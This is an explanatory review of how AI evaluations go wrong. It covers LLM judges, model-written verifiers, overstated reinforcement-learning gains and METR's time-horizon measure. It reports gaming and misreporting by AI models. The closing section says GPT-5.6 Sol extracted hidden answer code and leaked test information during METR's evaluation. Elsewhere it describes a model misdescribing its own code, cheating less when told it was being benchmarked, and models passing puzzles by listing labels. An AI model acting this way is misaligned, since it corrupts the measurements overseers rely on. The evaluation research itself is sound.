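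Fiedler prefers a different method from Lee and colleagues because they make different assumptions about what stays constant. Lee and colleagues show that prediction-powered inference becomes biased if the labelled outputs are more or less accurate than the scored ones, while the Rogan–Gladen correction is unaffected as long as the judge's error rates stay the same. Fiedler's results show that those rates can vary greatly between models. An evaluator who can get labels for each model therefore has good reason to use prediction-powered inference. *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (2026) provides software for this method that reports results from a judge only if people have labelled at least 15 items.

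Fiedler recommends that evaluators publish the judge's error rates for each model, the number of labels, and whether the same correction was applied to all the models. If the error rates clearly differ between models or Youden's index is low, Fiedler advises making a weaker claim instead of picking the method that gives the most favourable result.

### Models that write verifiers

A language model can also write a program that marks answers, but it may get the rules wrong. *VerifierBench* measures how often this happens. An agent gets a task's instructions and environment and writes a verifier without seeing a reference solution. The researchers then run the verifier on hidden test cases.

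The 4,993 cases cover 222 tasks in which agents call tools, change records or repair code. The 1,566 correct cases include both reference solutions and alternative solutions. The 3,427 incorrect cases include 798 attempts to trick the verifier. The researchers started with 267 tasks from existing benchmarks but dropped 45 because of faults in the original materials. In 35 of those, the benchmark's software counted skipped tests as passes.

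The verifiers written by the 19 models rejected 79.2% to 96.3% of incorrect solutions, depending on the model, but accepted only 21.1% to 70.2% of correct ones. The average acceptance rate was 79.2% for tool calls, 40.2% for code and 27.7% for changes to records.

Most of the wrong rejections (87.9% to 96.0% among the nine models with detailed records) came from verifiers that rejected every test case for their task. These verifiers have a false positive rate of zero, so they would get a perfect score on a test that used only incorrect solutions. Running each verifier on a single known correct solution would have identified all of them.

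The researchers also compared three models' verifiers on the same test cases and found three kinds of fault:

- **Input handling.** In a task about updating a user's profile, GPT-5.6 Sol's verifier tried to read a plain string as structured data. It failed and rejected all six correct solutions.
- **Checking rules.** Claude Opus 4.8's verifier for the same task accepted all six, but it didn't properly check that the user's name and email address had stayed the same. It accepted 12 of the 18 incorrect solutions.
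- **Execution.** Kimi K3's verifier for a Django repair judged nine of 15 cases correctly and ran out of time on the other six.

These cases illustrate the faults but don't show how common each one is, because the researchers chose them for that purpose.

The agents could test their verifiers on solutions they wrote themselves, but those solutions often shared the verifier's mistaken assumptions. One verifier written by GPT-6 Astra rejected any code change to a file named `__init__.py`, even though the task allowed such changes. The agent's test solution changed a different file and passed, while all four correct solutions in the hidden set changed an `__init__.py` file and failed. For eight other verifiers the researchers examined, the agent submitted the verifier without seeing it pass a correct solution.

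### Which way verifiers err

In the studies that Gupta and Joshi surveyed, answer rules tend to reject correct answers and judges tend to accept wrong ones, but the strength of these tendencies varies. Answer rules rejected 42% to 65% of correct answers on general science questions, compared with averages of 7% to 14% in mathematics. A weak judge using rubrics marked 19.8% of unmet science requirements as met and 4.4% of met ones as unmet. Some judges accept responses that contain no answer. Llama-3-70B accepted an average of 80.6% of responses that consisted only of a symbol, such as a colon, or a stock opening phrase.

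Both types have exceptions. AceMath-7B-RM, a model trained to score mathematical answers, accepted only 2.0% of incorrect answers but rejected 39.2% of correct ones. A rule-based verifier for logic puzzles checked only the labels a model predicted, so models could pass by listing labels instead of finding the underlying rule. One model did this on up to 74% of the hard puzzles. Gupta and Joshi conclude that whether a verifier tends to wrongly accept or wrongly reject answers depends more on what it checks and who wrote it than on its type.

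Verifiers written by models can also be too strict or too lenient. Those in *VerifierBench* were mostly too strict, but Shi and colleagues found the opposite problem in 603 verifiers that Scale had generated for office documents. All 603 gave the reference answer full marks. The researchers then changed the most important number in the reference documents for 38 tasks, and none of the 38 verifiers failed the altered document. Twenty-five still gave it full marks. The other 13 detected the error but deducted only 0.4% to 10.7%, because the final score was an average over many items.

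The initial check may explain much of the contrast. A verifier that rejects everything can't give full marks to a reference answer, so the check would have removed the main fault in *VerifierBench*. However, it can't detect a verifier that accepts too much. Scale now also tests new verifiers on a deliberately defective document, and Shi and colleagues recommend failing the whole document if a key figure is wrong.

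## Reinforcement-learning gains measured from understated baselines

In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), a model learns to write responses that a verifier accepts. Researchers usually start from a model that can already solve many of the problems, so they report how much its benchmark score rose. If a faulty test scores the starting model 15 points too low but scores the trained model correctly, the reported gain is 15 points too high.

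### How learning a format can look like learning to reason

Suppose a model answers 60% of problems correctly, but the verifier reads only answers inside a LaTeX box and the model leaves a quarter of its correct answers unboxed. Its measured score is 45%. During training, only boxed answers earn rewards, so the model learns to box them all. Its true accuracy also rises to 62%, and its measured score now matches. The measured gain is 17 points, of which 15 come from the format and 2 from better answers.

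A token limit can have the same effect if it cuts off the starting model's long responses and training makes its responses shorter. An unsuitable prompt can instead make the model reason worse. A better prompt can recover the points lost this way, though a better extraction rule can't, and neither change requires training.

### Seven papers with low starting scores

In *Incorrect Baseline Evaluations Call into Question Recent LLM-RL Claims* (2025), Chandak, Goel and Prabhu examined seven widely shared papers. They compared the scores the papers reported for their starting models with figures from Qwen, which developed most of the models, and from a standardised re-evaluation that Prabhu did with other researchers. Most of the papers had understated the starting scores. In quite a few cases, the trained model scored lower than the starting model did when tested properly. Likely causes of the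 understated scores included prompts, answer extraction, output limits and sampling temperature.

Baobao Algorithm Notes' *Do Recent LLM‑RL Papers Overstate Their Gains?* lists the seven papers:

- *Spurious Rewards* used random and incorrect rewards, among others.
- *Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning in Large Language Models with One Training Example* used a single problem.
- *Maximizing Confidence Alone Improves Reasoning*, *Learning to Reason without External Rewards* and *Unreasonable Effectiveness of Entropy Minimization* trained models to be more confident in their own outputs.
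- *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?* rewarded answers that agreed with the model's other answers.
- *Reinforcing General Reasoners without Verifiers* rewarded the probability that the model gave to the reference answer.

One of them, *Spurious Rewards* (Shao, Li and colleagues, 2025), reported that Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a small mathematics model, scored 49.4% on the 500 problems of MATH-500 before training. The re-evaluation had put it at 64.3%. To show how much the gains depend on the baseline, the last column below subtracts that higher figure from the trained models' scores.

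| Reward used in training | Reported gain | Score after training | Gain over 64.3% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answers | 29.1 | 78.5% | 14.2 |
| Majority vote of the model's own answers | 27.1 | 76.5% | 12.2 |
| Correct answers to one problem | 26.0 | 75.4% | 11.1 |
| Incorrect answers | 24.1 | 73.5% | 9.2 |
| Random | 21.4 | 70.8% | 6.5 |
| Any answer in a box | 13.8 | 63.2% | −1.1 |

About half the gain from correct rewards remains, and less than a third of the gain from random rewards. But this comparison mixes two test set-ups. If the better set-up would also have raised the trained models' scores by 15 points, the original gains would be correct. Finding out requires testing the base and trained models in the same way, which is why Chandak and colleagues asked researchers to publish their trained models and individual outputs.

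### What the criticised researchers found

Shao and colleagues tested the untrained model with five prompts and published the results in an appendix:

| Prompt | Accuracy on MATH-500 | Outputs with a readable answer |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen's default | 49.4% | 78.9% |
| "Math Problem:" before the question | 55.8% | 72.1% |
| Prompt from the re-evaluation | 61.6% | 93.1% |
| Prompt from SimpleRL-Zoo, another RLVR project | 63.2% | 85.4% |
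| Latin placeholder text ("Lorem ipsum…") | 68.8% | 84.1% |

They also trained the model with each prompt. Final scores were similar with the default prompt, the "Math Problem:" prompt and the SimpleRL-Zoo prompt. A better prompt therefore raised the starting score much more than the final one, which made the gain from training smaller. This supports the critique, at least for this model, although Shao and colleagues consider their main results robust to the choice of prompt.

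Answer format explains only part of the low baseline. With "Math Problem:", the model gave fewer readable answers than with the default prompt but got more problems right. With the placeholder text, accuracy rose by 19.4 points and the share of readable answers by only 5.2 points, so most of the accuracy gain must come from better answers.

Nobody knows why meaningless Latin helps, and other randomly chosen prompts did not always help. In a follow-up post, *Spurious Rewards and Spurious Prompts*, the Spurious Rewards team acknowledges that sensitivity to prompts makes baselines in different papers hard to compare.

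*Maximizing Confidence Alone Improves Reasoning* (Prabhudesai, Chen and colleagues, 2025), another of the criticised papers, describes a method that rewards a model for being confident. According to Baobao Algorithm Notes, the critique attributed the paper's low baseline to a format that the starting model failed to follow. The revised version still reports gains for models from the Qwen, Mistral and Llama families.

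### Gains that survive a common test

The re-evaluation also tested trained models, using the same software for all and settings suited to each. SimpleRL-Zoo's training raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's MATH-500 score from 64.3% to 76.9%, so a low baseline can't explain every gain. But most of the methods applied to a small model already trained on a stronger model's reasoning brought no significant improvement.

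Chance matters more on small benchmarks. The AIME competition has 30 problems a year, so one more correct answer adds 3.3 points. On AIME 2024, Qwen2.5-Math-7B averaged 20.7% over ten runs, with a standard deviation of 3.8 points between runs. The SimpleRL-Zoo version averaged 22.7%, with a standard deviation of 5.2. The standard error of the difference is √(3.8²/10 + 5.2²/10), or about 2.0 points, as large as the difference. A researcher who ran each model once could easily have found a gain of eight points or a loss of four.

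Hardware and software also affect scores. The same model scored differently on different computing clusters, and one model scored 22.2% on AIME 2024 with one evaluation harness and 17.7% with another. For small benchmarks, the re-evaluation recommends running each model at least ten times and reporting the spread alongside the average.

### Measuring the format's share

*Same Answer, New Box* (Lyu, 2026) gives the clearest measurement of the format effect. It avoids the problem of mixed set-ups by scoring the same saved outputs twice. Lyu compared four pairs of models with about 7 billion parameters, each pairing a base model with a version of it trained with RLVR. Two of the pairs shared a base model. The training used mathematics, but the tests were general multiple-choice benchmarks, where a gain might suggest that reasoning skills had transferred.

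Lyu first scored the outputs with extraction rules copied from public code, most of which look for a boxed answer. A second extractor accepted answers that were boxed or stated plainly in the text. On one question from the science benchmark ARC-Challenge, a base model ended with "The correct answer is B) 5 m/s" and its trained version put B in a box. A rule that read only boxes accepted just the trained model's answer. Across 500 ARC-Challenge questions, the trained model's measured gain over the base model was 30.6 points with that rule and 9.8 with the second extractor.

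Across 46 comparisons, answer format accounted for 82% of the average gain, which fell from 22.5 points to 4.0 when format was excluded. The estimate was 77% when language models read a sample of the responses without seeing the answer key. When the prompt asked for a boxed answer, the share was still 79%.

These figures cover only comparisons where the public code showed a clear gain. Including every comparison with a nonzero gain lowers the share to 75%. Lyu also chose which extractors to apply to which benchmarks, so the 82% does not apply directly to published scores.

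It also does not apply to every model or subject. On MATH-500 and GSM8K, both versions boxed nearly all their readable answers, and scoring only boxed answers showed almost no gain from formatting. The same was true of a 32-billion-parameter model trained with a different recipe, whose base version already used boxes when asked.

### Training on random rewards

Shao and colleagues had included random rewards to find out how little information RLVR needs. They trained with GRPO (group relative policy optimisation), a common algorithm. For each problem the model wrote 16 responses, and the program gave each one a reward of 1 or 0 with equal probability, whatever it contained. GRPO subtracts the average reward for the 16 responses from each reward, then makes responses with a positive result more likely and those with a negative result less likely. Training was therefore as likely to discourage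 a correct response as to encourage it.

After 300 training steps, Qwen2.5-Math-7B had gained 21.4 points on MATH-500, compared with 29.1 from correct rewards. Its final score of 70.8% was only two points above the untrained model's score with placeholder text, whereas correct rewards took it almost ten points above.

The random rewards did not work for most other models. Llama and OLMo models gained little or got worse with them, although correct rewards improved several. The benefit also depended on the benchmark. On AIME 2024, random rewards added 10.2 points and correct rewards added 15.3. On AIME 2025, whose problems appeared after the models' training data was collected, correct rewards had a clear advantage, while the other rewards changed the score by between −0.4 and +4.5 points.

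### Three explanations for the gain

Shao and colleagues attribute the gain to clipping, a part of GRPO that limits how far each update can change the model. In their experiments, the limit was 20% above or below a token's previous probability. A token with a probability of 85% could never reach its upper limit of 102%, but one with a probability of 2% would reach its limit at 2.4%. Beyond that point, rewards no longer raise the probability, but penalties still lower it. Over many random rewards, this favours what the model already tends to write.

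Qwen2.5-Math-7B wrote Python code as part of its reasoning, without running it, in 65% of its responses. Those responses were correct 60.9% of the time, compared with 28.0% for the rest. Training on random rewards raised the share with code to as much as 95.6%. If the two accuracy rates had stayed the same, that shift would have raised the score to about 59%, which accounts for roughly half of the gain.

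If clipping explains why random rewards help, they should stop helping when researchers remove clipping, and they should help only models whose habits are useful. Llama models wrote no code, and one OLMo model almost always wrote code but did worse with it. Without clipping, Qwen2.5-Math-7B did not improve on average, though some runs still improved a great deal. Oertell, Zhan and colleagues found a related bias in a much simpler problem with two equally good actions, where GRPO favoured the action that was already more likely and REINFORCE, a standard alternative, did not.

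A second possibility is contamination, meaning that the model saw the benchmark during its original training. *Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) proposes that random rewards prompt Qwen models to retrieve memorised answers, and *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) starts from a similar hypothesis. If this is right, the gains should disappear on new problems. There is good evidence of memorisation. Gupta and Joshi report that Qwen2.5-Math-7B could complete 54.6% of MATH-500 problems from the first 60% of their text, compared with 3.8% for Llama3.1-8B. On an uncontaminated benchmark, only correct rewards gave stable gains. The weak results on AIME 2025 also fit this explanation, though Shao and colleagues suggest that those problems may be less like what the model already knew.

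According to *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025), clipping under random rewards mainly changes how varied a model's outputs are. The paper attributes the gains from random rewards to the model's strength, because a strong model writes few wrong responses, so random rewards reinforce fewer mistakes and do less damage. If so, strong models from any family should gain, including on new problems, and the paper reports some gains for models other than Qwen.

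*Probe with Participation Trophies* (Mao, Yu and colleagues, 2026) tested these accounts on versions of OLMo-2 7B saved at different points in its original training. The test used newly generated arithmetic word problems, so memorised answers could not explain a gain. The researchers gave identical responses with identical random rewards to two versions, one from the end of general training and the other from early in the next stage, which used more carefully selected data.

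| Source of the responses | Average gain, earlier version | Average gain, later version |
|---|---|---|
| Earlier version | 0.6 points | 4.5 points |
| Later version | 2.9 points | 13.7 points |

The later version gained more from the same responses, so the number of mistakes rewarded by chance can't explain the difference. Mao and colleagues conclude that random rewards can bring out skills a model has but does not yet use reliably.

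Some of those skills may be formatting. In another experiment they replaced the questions with random tokens but kept the instructions, which specified how to write the final answer. The best of 32 runs rose from 20.5% to 68.5% on real problems. Without the instructions, no run exceeded 23%. This training contained no mathematics problems, but it could teach a model the answer format. Scoring the saved outputs with a second extractor, as Lyu did, would show how much of the rise came from formatting.

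The explanations are compatible, and how much each matters may differ between models. *Mirage or Method?* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) links such surprising results to how well a model already suits the task.

### Controls for a claimed training gain

A study can rule out most of these problems with a few additional tests:

- **A strong baseline.** The starting model should get the best prompt and settings that others can reproduce, chosen on separate problems so that the choice doesn't overfit the benchmark. Both models need the same extraction rules and an adequate token limit. Scoring saved outputs with a second extractor is cheap, much like the check for reimplemented benchmarks.
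- **Format-only and random rewards.** In the conference version of *Spurious Rewards*, the researchers recommend such training runs as controls. In their own experiment, correct rewards added 15.3 points more than rewards for using a box and 7.7 more than random rewards. Because random training is erratic, one run is not enough.
- **More than one model family.** Of the 46 studies in Gupta and Joshi's survey that trained a model, 44 used Qwen. A method that works only on Qwen may depend on habits or memorised problems that other models lack.
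- **Problems newer than the model.** These limit the effect of contamination, but recent competitions are small. A gain of one or two points on AIME 2025 could easily be chance, so researchers need repeated runs and preferably several new benchmarks.

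## METR's time horizon: human baselines and a fitting error

The understated baselines in RLVR studies were models' scores before training. METR, a non-profit in Berkeley that evaluates AI models, uses people as its baseline. It converts a model's results on software tasks into hours of human work, a measure called the time horizon. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) proposed this measure because the real-world meaning of benchmark scores was unclear. If a model has a 50% time horizon of two hours, METR predicts that the model will succeed half the time on tasks that take a skilled person two hours. The model usually finishes such tasks several times faster than the person.

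METR's chart of rising time horizons became one of the best-known pieces of evidence about AI progress. Transformer's critical article *Against the METR graph* says people share it to suggest that AI may soon replace a large part of the world's knowledge workers. Each model's time horizon depends on a fitted curve and on how long people take to complete the tasks, which METR often had to estimate.

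### From pass rates to hours

The version of the benchmark that METR introduced in January 2026 has 228 tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. The shortest take a person about a second and none takes more than 30 hours. Each model attempts each task several times, and a verifier passes or fails each attempt. METR then fits a logistic curve to the model's results, which Alexander Barry's March 2026 research note for METR gives as:

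p = σ(β(log h − log t)), where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^−x)

Here p is the predicted chance of success on a task that takes a person time t. The fitting program chooses h and β to make the observed passes and failures as likely as possible. When t equals h, the formula gives σ(0), which is 50%, so h is the 50% time horizon. The slope β determines how quickly p falls as tasks get longer.

The formula is easier to read as odds, the chance of success divided by the chance of failure:

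p/(1 − p) = (h/t)^β

An 80% chance of success means odds of 4 to 1. Setting (h/t)^β equal to 4 and solving for t gives the 80% time horizon, h(1/4)^(1/β). For a model with a 50% horizon of 12 hours, the 80% horizon is about 2.1 hours if β is 0.8 and about 1.2 hours if β is 0.6. Claude Opus 4.6, which had the longest 50% horizon in March 2026, had a 50% horizon of about 12 hours and an 80% horizon of about 1 hour 10 minutes, so its slope, β, was about 0.6.

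The 50% success rate at a model's time horizon is an average across tasks of that length, and the model may consistently pass some and consistently fail others. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* gives the example of GPT-5, whose horizon was 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks of 90 minutes to 3 hours, it always passed about a third, always failed another third and had mixed results on the rest. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found that a model's attempts at a task all had the same outcome 83% of the time, compared with about 60% if attempts were independent. Repeating a task therefore adds little information, and the precision of a horizon estimate depends mainly on the number of different tasks.

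### The penalty that flattened the curves

Until 3 March 2026, METR's program subtracted a penalty of β² when it searched for the most likely curve, which favoured flatter curves. Such penalties, known as regularisation, are common in machine learning because they stop a model from fitting noise. Barry calls this one a mistake. It made every curve slightly too flat, which raised the 50% horizons of strong models and lowered those of weak ones.

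The direction of the error depends on where most of the tasks lie on the curve. The penalty applied only to the slope, so the curve still had to match the model's overall success rate, and it flattened by turning around a point somewhere in the middle of the data. A strong model passes most tasks, so that point is above 50%, and a flatter curve falls to 50% at a longer task length. A weak model fails most tasks, so the point is below 50%, and a flatter curve reaches 50% at a shorter task length.

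Suppose a strong model passes 70% of three-hour tasks and a weak one passes 30% of 15-minute tasks, and that these rates stay fixed while the slope falls from 0.7 to 0.6:

| Model | Horizon | Slope 0.7 | Slope 0.6 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong | 50% | 10.1 hours | 12.3 hours | +22% |
| Strong | 80% | 1 hour 23 minutes | 1 hour 13 minutes | −12% |
| Weak | 50% | 4.5 minutes | 3.7 minutes | −18% |
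| Weak | 80% | 37 seconds | 22 seconds | −41% |

METR's correction lowered recent models' 50% horizons by up to 20%, so the old figures were up to 25% too high. It changed earlier models' 50% horizons less but their 80% horizons more, because the penalty had pushed those down. The fault was in the program that converted task verdicts into time horizons, so none of the verdicts changed.

### When failing an easy task raises the score

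Mistakes on very easy tasks can also flatten the curve. The logistic formula predicts near-certain success on the shortest tasks, so a failure there lowers the log-likelihood by a lot, 6.9 if the predicted chance of success was 99.9%, compared with 2.3 if it was 90%. The fitting program can reduce this penalty by flattening the curve, which for a strong model lengthens the 50% horizon.

Barry tested this by changing Opus 4.6's results so that the model passed every task shorter than 15 minutes. This change could only improve the model's record, yet its 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9. Its 80% horizon nearly doubled, to more than two hours.

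Barry also tried 11 other ways of fitting the data, including a curve that never rises above 99.5% and several methods that assume no particular formula. For Opus 4.6, estimates from the reasonable methods differed by a factor of about 1.5 for the 50% horizon and 2 for the 80% horizon. Barry compared the methods by leaving out one family of similar tasks at a time and predicting the results on that family. The most accurate method used the same slope for every model and gives Opus 4.6 a 50% horizon of about 8 hours 20 minutes. This is a good reason to think 12 hours was too high, although the comparison covered all the models, not just Opus 4.6.

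The choice of tasks matters at least as much. METR has published 34 of the 228 tasks, so a model could have seen them in training. Leaving them out changes most models' 50% horizons by 5% to 10%, but cuts Opus 4.6's from 11 hours 59 minutes to 7 hours 11 minutes.

Almost all of that drop comes from the five tasks that METR's suite takes from RE-Bench, a benchmark of machine-learning research. Opus 4.6 passed every attempt at three tasks that Opus 4.5 had passed on 0%, 25% and 50% of attempts, and it passed 86% of attempts at a fourth, up from 25%. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on any of the public tasks, and METR found no sign in simple checks that the model had memorised them. The tasks involve optimising something, and Opus 4.6 is also unusually good at other tasks of that kind. Barry therefore considers the scores legitimate and the drop an example of how much a few tasks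 can matter.

### How METR measures human time

METR pays professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, with about five years of relevant experience on average, to attempt the tasks as quickly as they can. They generally get the same instructions and tools as the models. According to Nguyen and Fithian, about four people typically attempt each task. METR discards the failed attempts and takes the geometric mean of the successful times, which gives very slow attempts less influence than an ordinary average would. For times of one hour and four hours, the geometric mean is two hours and the ordinary average is two and a half.

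For 29% of the tasks, METR has no usable human times and relies on an expert's estimate. This is most common for the longest tasks, which matter most for recent models. According to METR's *Time Horizon 1.1*, only five of the 31 tasks that take at least eight hours have measured times.

Barry estimated the noise in single attempts from the spread of times among people who completed the same task, and the noise in experts' estimates from tasks that had both an estimate and measured times. About 80% of single attempts fell within a factor of three of the task's true length, and 80% of estimates fell within a factor of four. If people's errors are independent, these figures imply that the geometric mean of four attempts would be within a factor of about 1.65 of the true length 80% of the time. But a long task usually has only one expert's estimate.

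### Why the longest tasks are probably shorter than they look

Even if estimates are as likely to be too high as too low, the longest estimates will tend to be too high. Suppose a benchmark has 100 tasks that really take four hours and 10 that really take 16 hours. Estimators get the length right 80% of the time, overestimate it by a factor of four 10% of the time and underestimate it by a factor of four 10% of the time. They will label 18 tasks as 16 hours long, but only eight of those really take 16 hours and the other ten take four. More than half of the "16-hour" tasks are therefore easier than labeled, because there were more short tasks to misjudge.

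A model that passes these mislabelled tasks gets credit for 16-hour work, which inflates the 50% horizon of the strongest models. The 80% horizon tends to be too low, because it is more sensitive to long tasks with labels that are too short, and a model that fails such a task appears to have failed something easy.

Barry tried two ways of measuring the effect. The simpler one treated every task longer than eight hours as an eight-hour task, which lowered recent models' 50% horizons by 10% to 15%. The second, called SIMEX (simulate and extrapolate), adds more random error to the human times, measures how the horizon changes, and projects the trend backwards to estimate the horizon with no error. For Opus 4.6 this gave 7 hours 38 minutes, a reduction of 36%. The projection is very uncertain, because adding about as much noise as the data already contain sometimes left the horizon unchanged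 in the simulations and sometimes increased it by as much as 150%. For leading models, Barry's best guess is a reduction of about 30%, with anything from 0% to 60% possible.

These are the results for Opus 4.6 under different choices. Some are approximate because they come from percentage changes that Barry published:

| Analysis | 50% horizon | 80% horizon |
|---|---|---|
| METR's standard method | 11 h 59 min | about 1 h 10 min |
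| Same slope for every model | about 8 h 20 min | about 1 h 35 min |
| Private tasks only | 7 h 11 min | about 50 min |
| Adjusted for noise in human times | 7 h 38 min | 1 h 16 min |
| Private tasks only, adjusted for noise | 5 h 20 min | 1 h 1 min |

Most of the alternatives Barry examined fall within METR's published confidence intervals, which often extend a factor of two in each direction. METR calculates these intervals by repeatedly resampling the tasks and attempts, so they account for the choice of tasks but not for error in the human times. Since most of the changes lower the 50% horizon, the true figure is more likely to be below 12 hours than above it, unless some other correction would raise it.

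### Counting people's failures

METR discards failed human attempts, which makes tasks look shorter. If someone gives up after six hours, the task probably takes that person more than six hours. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, found that accounting for failures raised models' time horizons by 28% to 47%, roughly enough to cancel Barry's correction for noise.

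METR had already accepted part of this criticism. In a January 2026 note for METR, Thomas Kwa acknowledged that counting failures would increase the estimated task lengths, but wrote that people often failed for reasons unrelated to a task's difficulty. If so, counting every failure would overcorrect, and the right adjustment is between zero and ErnestScribbler's figures.

Kwa, one of the main authors of the time-horizon paper, also says that using ordinary averages instead of geometric means would increase human times by about 25%, and that hiring top engineers, such as those at AI companies, would shorten them. METR's testers are new to each task, so someone who already knew the project would be faster. METR therefore recommends thinking of a two-hour task as one that would take a new employee or freelancer two hours.

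These objections affect the length of the horizons more than the trend. If every human time were twice as long, every model's horizon would double too, but horizons would still take the same time to double. ErnestScribbler found that a consistent error as large as the typical difference between people would move horizons by a factor of 2.3, but every version of the analysis changed the doubling time by less than 10%.

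An error that grows with task length could change the trend, because recent models' horizons depend on long tasks and older models' horizons depend on short ones. If METR had overestimated the length of only the long tasks, progress would look faster than it was. If it had given the hardest tasks to its best testers, the recorded times for those tasks would be too short and progress would look slower than it was. ErnestScribbler could not test for the second possibility and asked METR for the data. Kwa mentions a colleague's concern that, with so few measured times for long tasks, METR could have misjudged how much progress accelerated in 2025.

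### Ten times longer, but not always ten times harder

The time horizon calculation also relies on the assumption that difficulty for a model rises in a straight line with the logarithm of human time (log t). Nguyen and Fithian tested this on results from 26 models by replacing log t in the formula with a flexible curve shared by all the models. On all 12 measures they used, the curve predicted results on unseen task families better than the straight line did. The improvement was largest for models with horizons between 2 and 15 minutes.

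Their curve is nearly flat between 2 and 30 minutes, so tasks in that range are about equally hard for models even though some take people 15 times as long as others. A model whose horizon grows from 3 to 30 minutes has therefore improved much less than one whose horizon grows from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both increases are tenfold and look the same on METR's chart.

Nguyen and Fithian also calculated an ability score for each model that is not expressed in human time. After rescaling, these scores matched METR's published horizons almost exactly, and more closely than their own improved horizons did. METR's figures may therefore measure general ability on these tasks well but be less accurate as a number of hours. The old and new curves nearly coincide for the strongest models, so this criticism has little effect on the Opus 4.6 estimate.

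### Tasks that asked for one score and required another

Faults in individual tasks also affected the results. Anthropic's guide to evaluating agents describes several tasks in METR's suite that told the agent to reach a stated score but required a higher score to pass. A model failed if it stopped at the target as instructed, but could pass if it ignored the target and kept optimising. According to Anthropic, this penalised its Claude models for following instructions.

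These errors are false negatives, and they favour some models over others because they depend on how literally a model follows instructions. They may also have affected the human times. METR generally gives people the same instructions and uses the same verifier, so anyone who stopped at the target would also have failed, and METR would have discarded their time.

METR found other faults when it revised the suite in January 2026. It added 73 tasks, removed 15 and updated 53. It usually changed or removed a task because the description was confusing, the scoring had an error, or the task was easy to pass without doing the work. METR also moved from its own evaluation harness to Inspect, which made little difference to most estimates.

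The revised suite gave noticeably different horizons, measured here in minutes:

| Model | Old suite | New suite | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (November 2023 version) | 8.5 | 3.6 | −57% |
| GPT-4 (March 2023 version) | 5.4 | 3.5 | −35% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 56 | 60 | +7% |
| GPT-5 | 138 | 214 | +55% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 289 | 320 | +11% |

Because time horizon estimates fell for older models and rose for newer ones, the doubling time since 2023 dropped from 165 days to 131. METR thinks the new tasks probably have a slightly different mix of difficulty, so the two suites measure slightly different things. The change in the trend is larger than any ErnestScribbler got by reanalysing the human times.

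METR uses language models, keyword searches and manual checks to flag attempts in which a model may have cheated. Several people then review the flagged attempts and decide how to score them. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol received three different time horizon estimates, depending on how such attempts were treated.

### Beyond 16 hours

On 8 May 2026, METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview to its chart, with a notice that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with the existing tasks. The suite has too few long tasks. If a model's true horizon is 40 hours and its slope is 0.6, the formula predicts that it will succeed 54% of the time even on a 30-hour task, which is longer than nearly everything in the suite. METR would have no tasks where it could observe a success rate below half, so the estimate would depend entirely on extending the curve past the data.

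The estimates had been getting less certain well before that limit. On the old suite, Claude Opus 4.5's 95% interval ran from 1 hour 50 minutes to 21 hours. Doubling the number of tasks of eight hours or more narrowed it to between 2 hours 50 minutes and 12 hours. The forum post *i underestimated ai capabilities again* also doesn't take Opus 4.6's 12-hour figure literally, because there are few very long tasks and the human times for them are more often guesses.

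METR has since changed the suite again. On 20 November 2026 it published an update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), the new suite includes more open-ended work and tasks that would take people far longer than the old ones. METR still measures a task's difficulty by how long it takes people.

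Some of the new tasks also deal with a limit of automatic verifiers. METR had previously found that agents did substantially worse when it judged their work as a whole instead of scoring it automatically. In one new task, models design AI evaluations and METR's researchers score them. The researchers considered none of the designs useful. In another, models score philosophical arguments, and they did worse than people.

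Longer tasks let the suite measure longer time horizons, but they are the hardest to time. METR had to estimate human times for 26 of the 31 longest tasks in the previous suite. Difficulty also may not keep rising with human time as it did on shorter tasks. Nguyen and Fithian recommend plotting each task's difficulty for models against its human time and publishing the plot, which would show any other flat stretch like the one between 2 and 30 minutes.

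## GPT-5.6 Sol: a result that depended on which runs counted

In June 2026, METR tested GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI's new flagship model, shortly before its release. The model cheated so often that its estimated time horizon depended heavily on how METR scored the runs in which it cheated. In *Summary of METR's predeployment evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol*, METR (2026) gave three estimates, ranging from about 11 to more than 270 hours, and considered none of them a robust measurement.

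### How METR identified cheating

METR defines cheating as improving a result by exploiting bugs in the test environment or using strategies the task forbids. On one task, GPT-5.6 Sol extracted hidden source code that detailed the expected answer. On another, it included code in its intermediate submissions that revealed information about the hidden tests. METR detected more cheating by GPT-5.6 Sol than by any other public model it had tested on the same scaffold.

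METR runs a model six times on each task, and several people review the runs that software or staff have flagged. Reviewers can misjudge a run, especially if they rely on the model's own account of it. In a small study of Claude Fable 5.2, peralice (2026, *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*) at first mistook the flagged runs for grader errors, but a closer look showed that the model had misdescribed its own code.

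METR believes that prompts and task wording also affect how often a model cheats, and the same study supports this. In an environment built to tempt models, peralice added one line stating that the environment belonged to a benchmark of agent behaviour. Fable 5.2's cheating rate fell from 34% to 7%, while Fable 5.1's fell only from 57% to 53%. A small change in the prompt can therefore change how many runs are in dispute.

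### Three estimates from the same runs

METR's standard rule counts a cheating run as a failure. It also calculated the time horizon with those runs counted as successes and with them left out:

| Cheating runs | 50% time horizon | 95% interval | Success on a 30-hour task (illustration) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Counted as failures | about 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours | 36% |
| Dropped | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours | 63% |
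| Counted as successes | more than 270 hours | – | 79% |

The last column assumes that all three curves have a slope of 0.6, about the same as Claude Opus 4.6's. The real slopes probably differ, but the column shows why the estimates are so far apart. When the curve is this shallow, a difference of 43 percentage points on the longest tasks becomes a 24-fold difference in hours.

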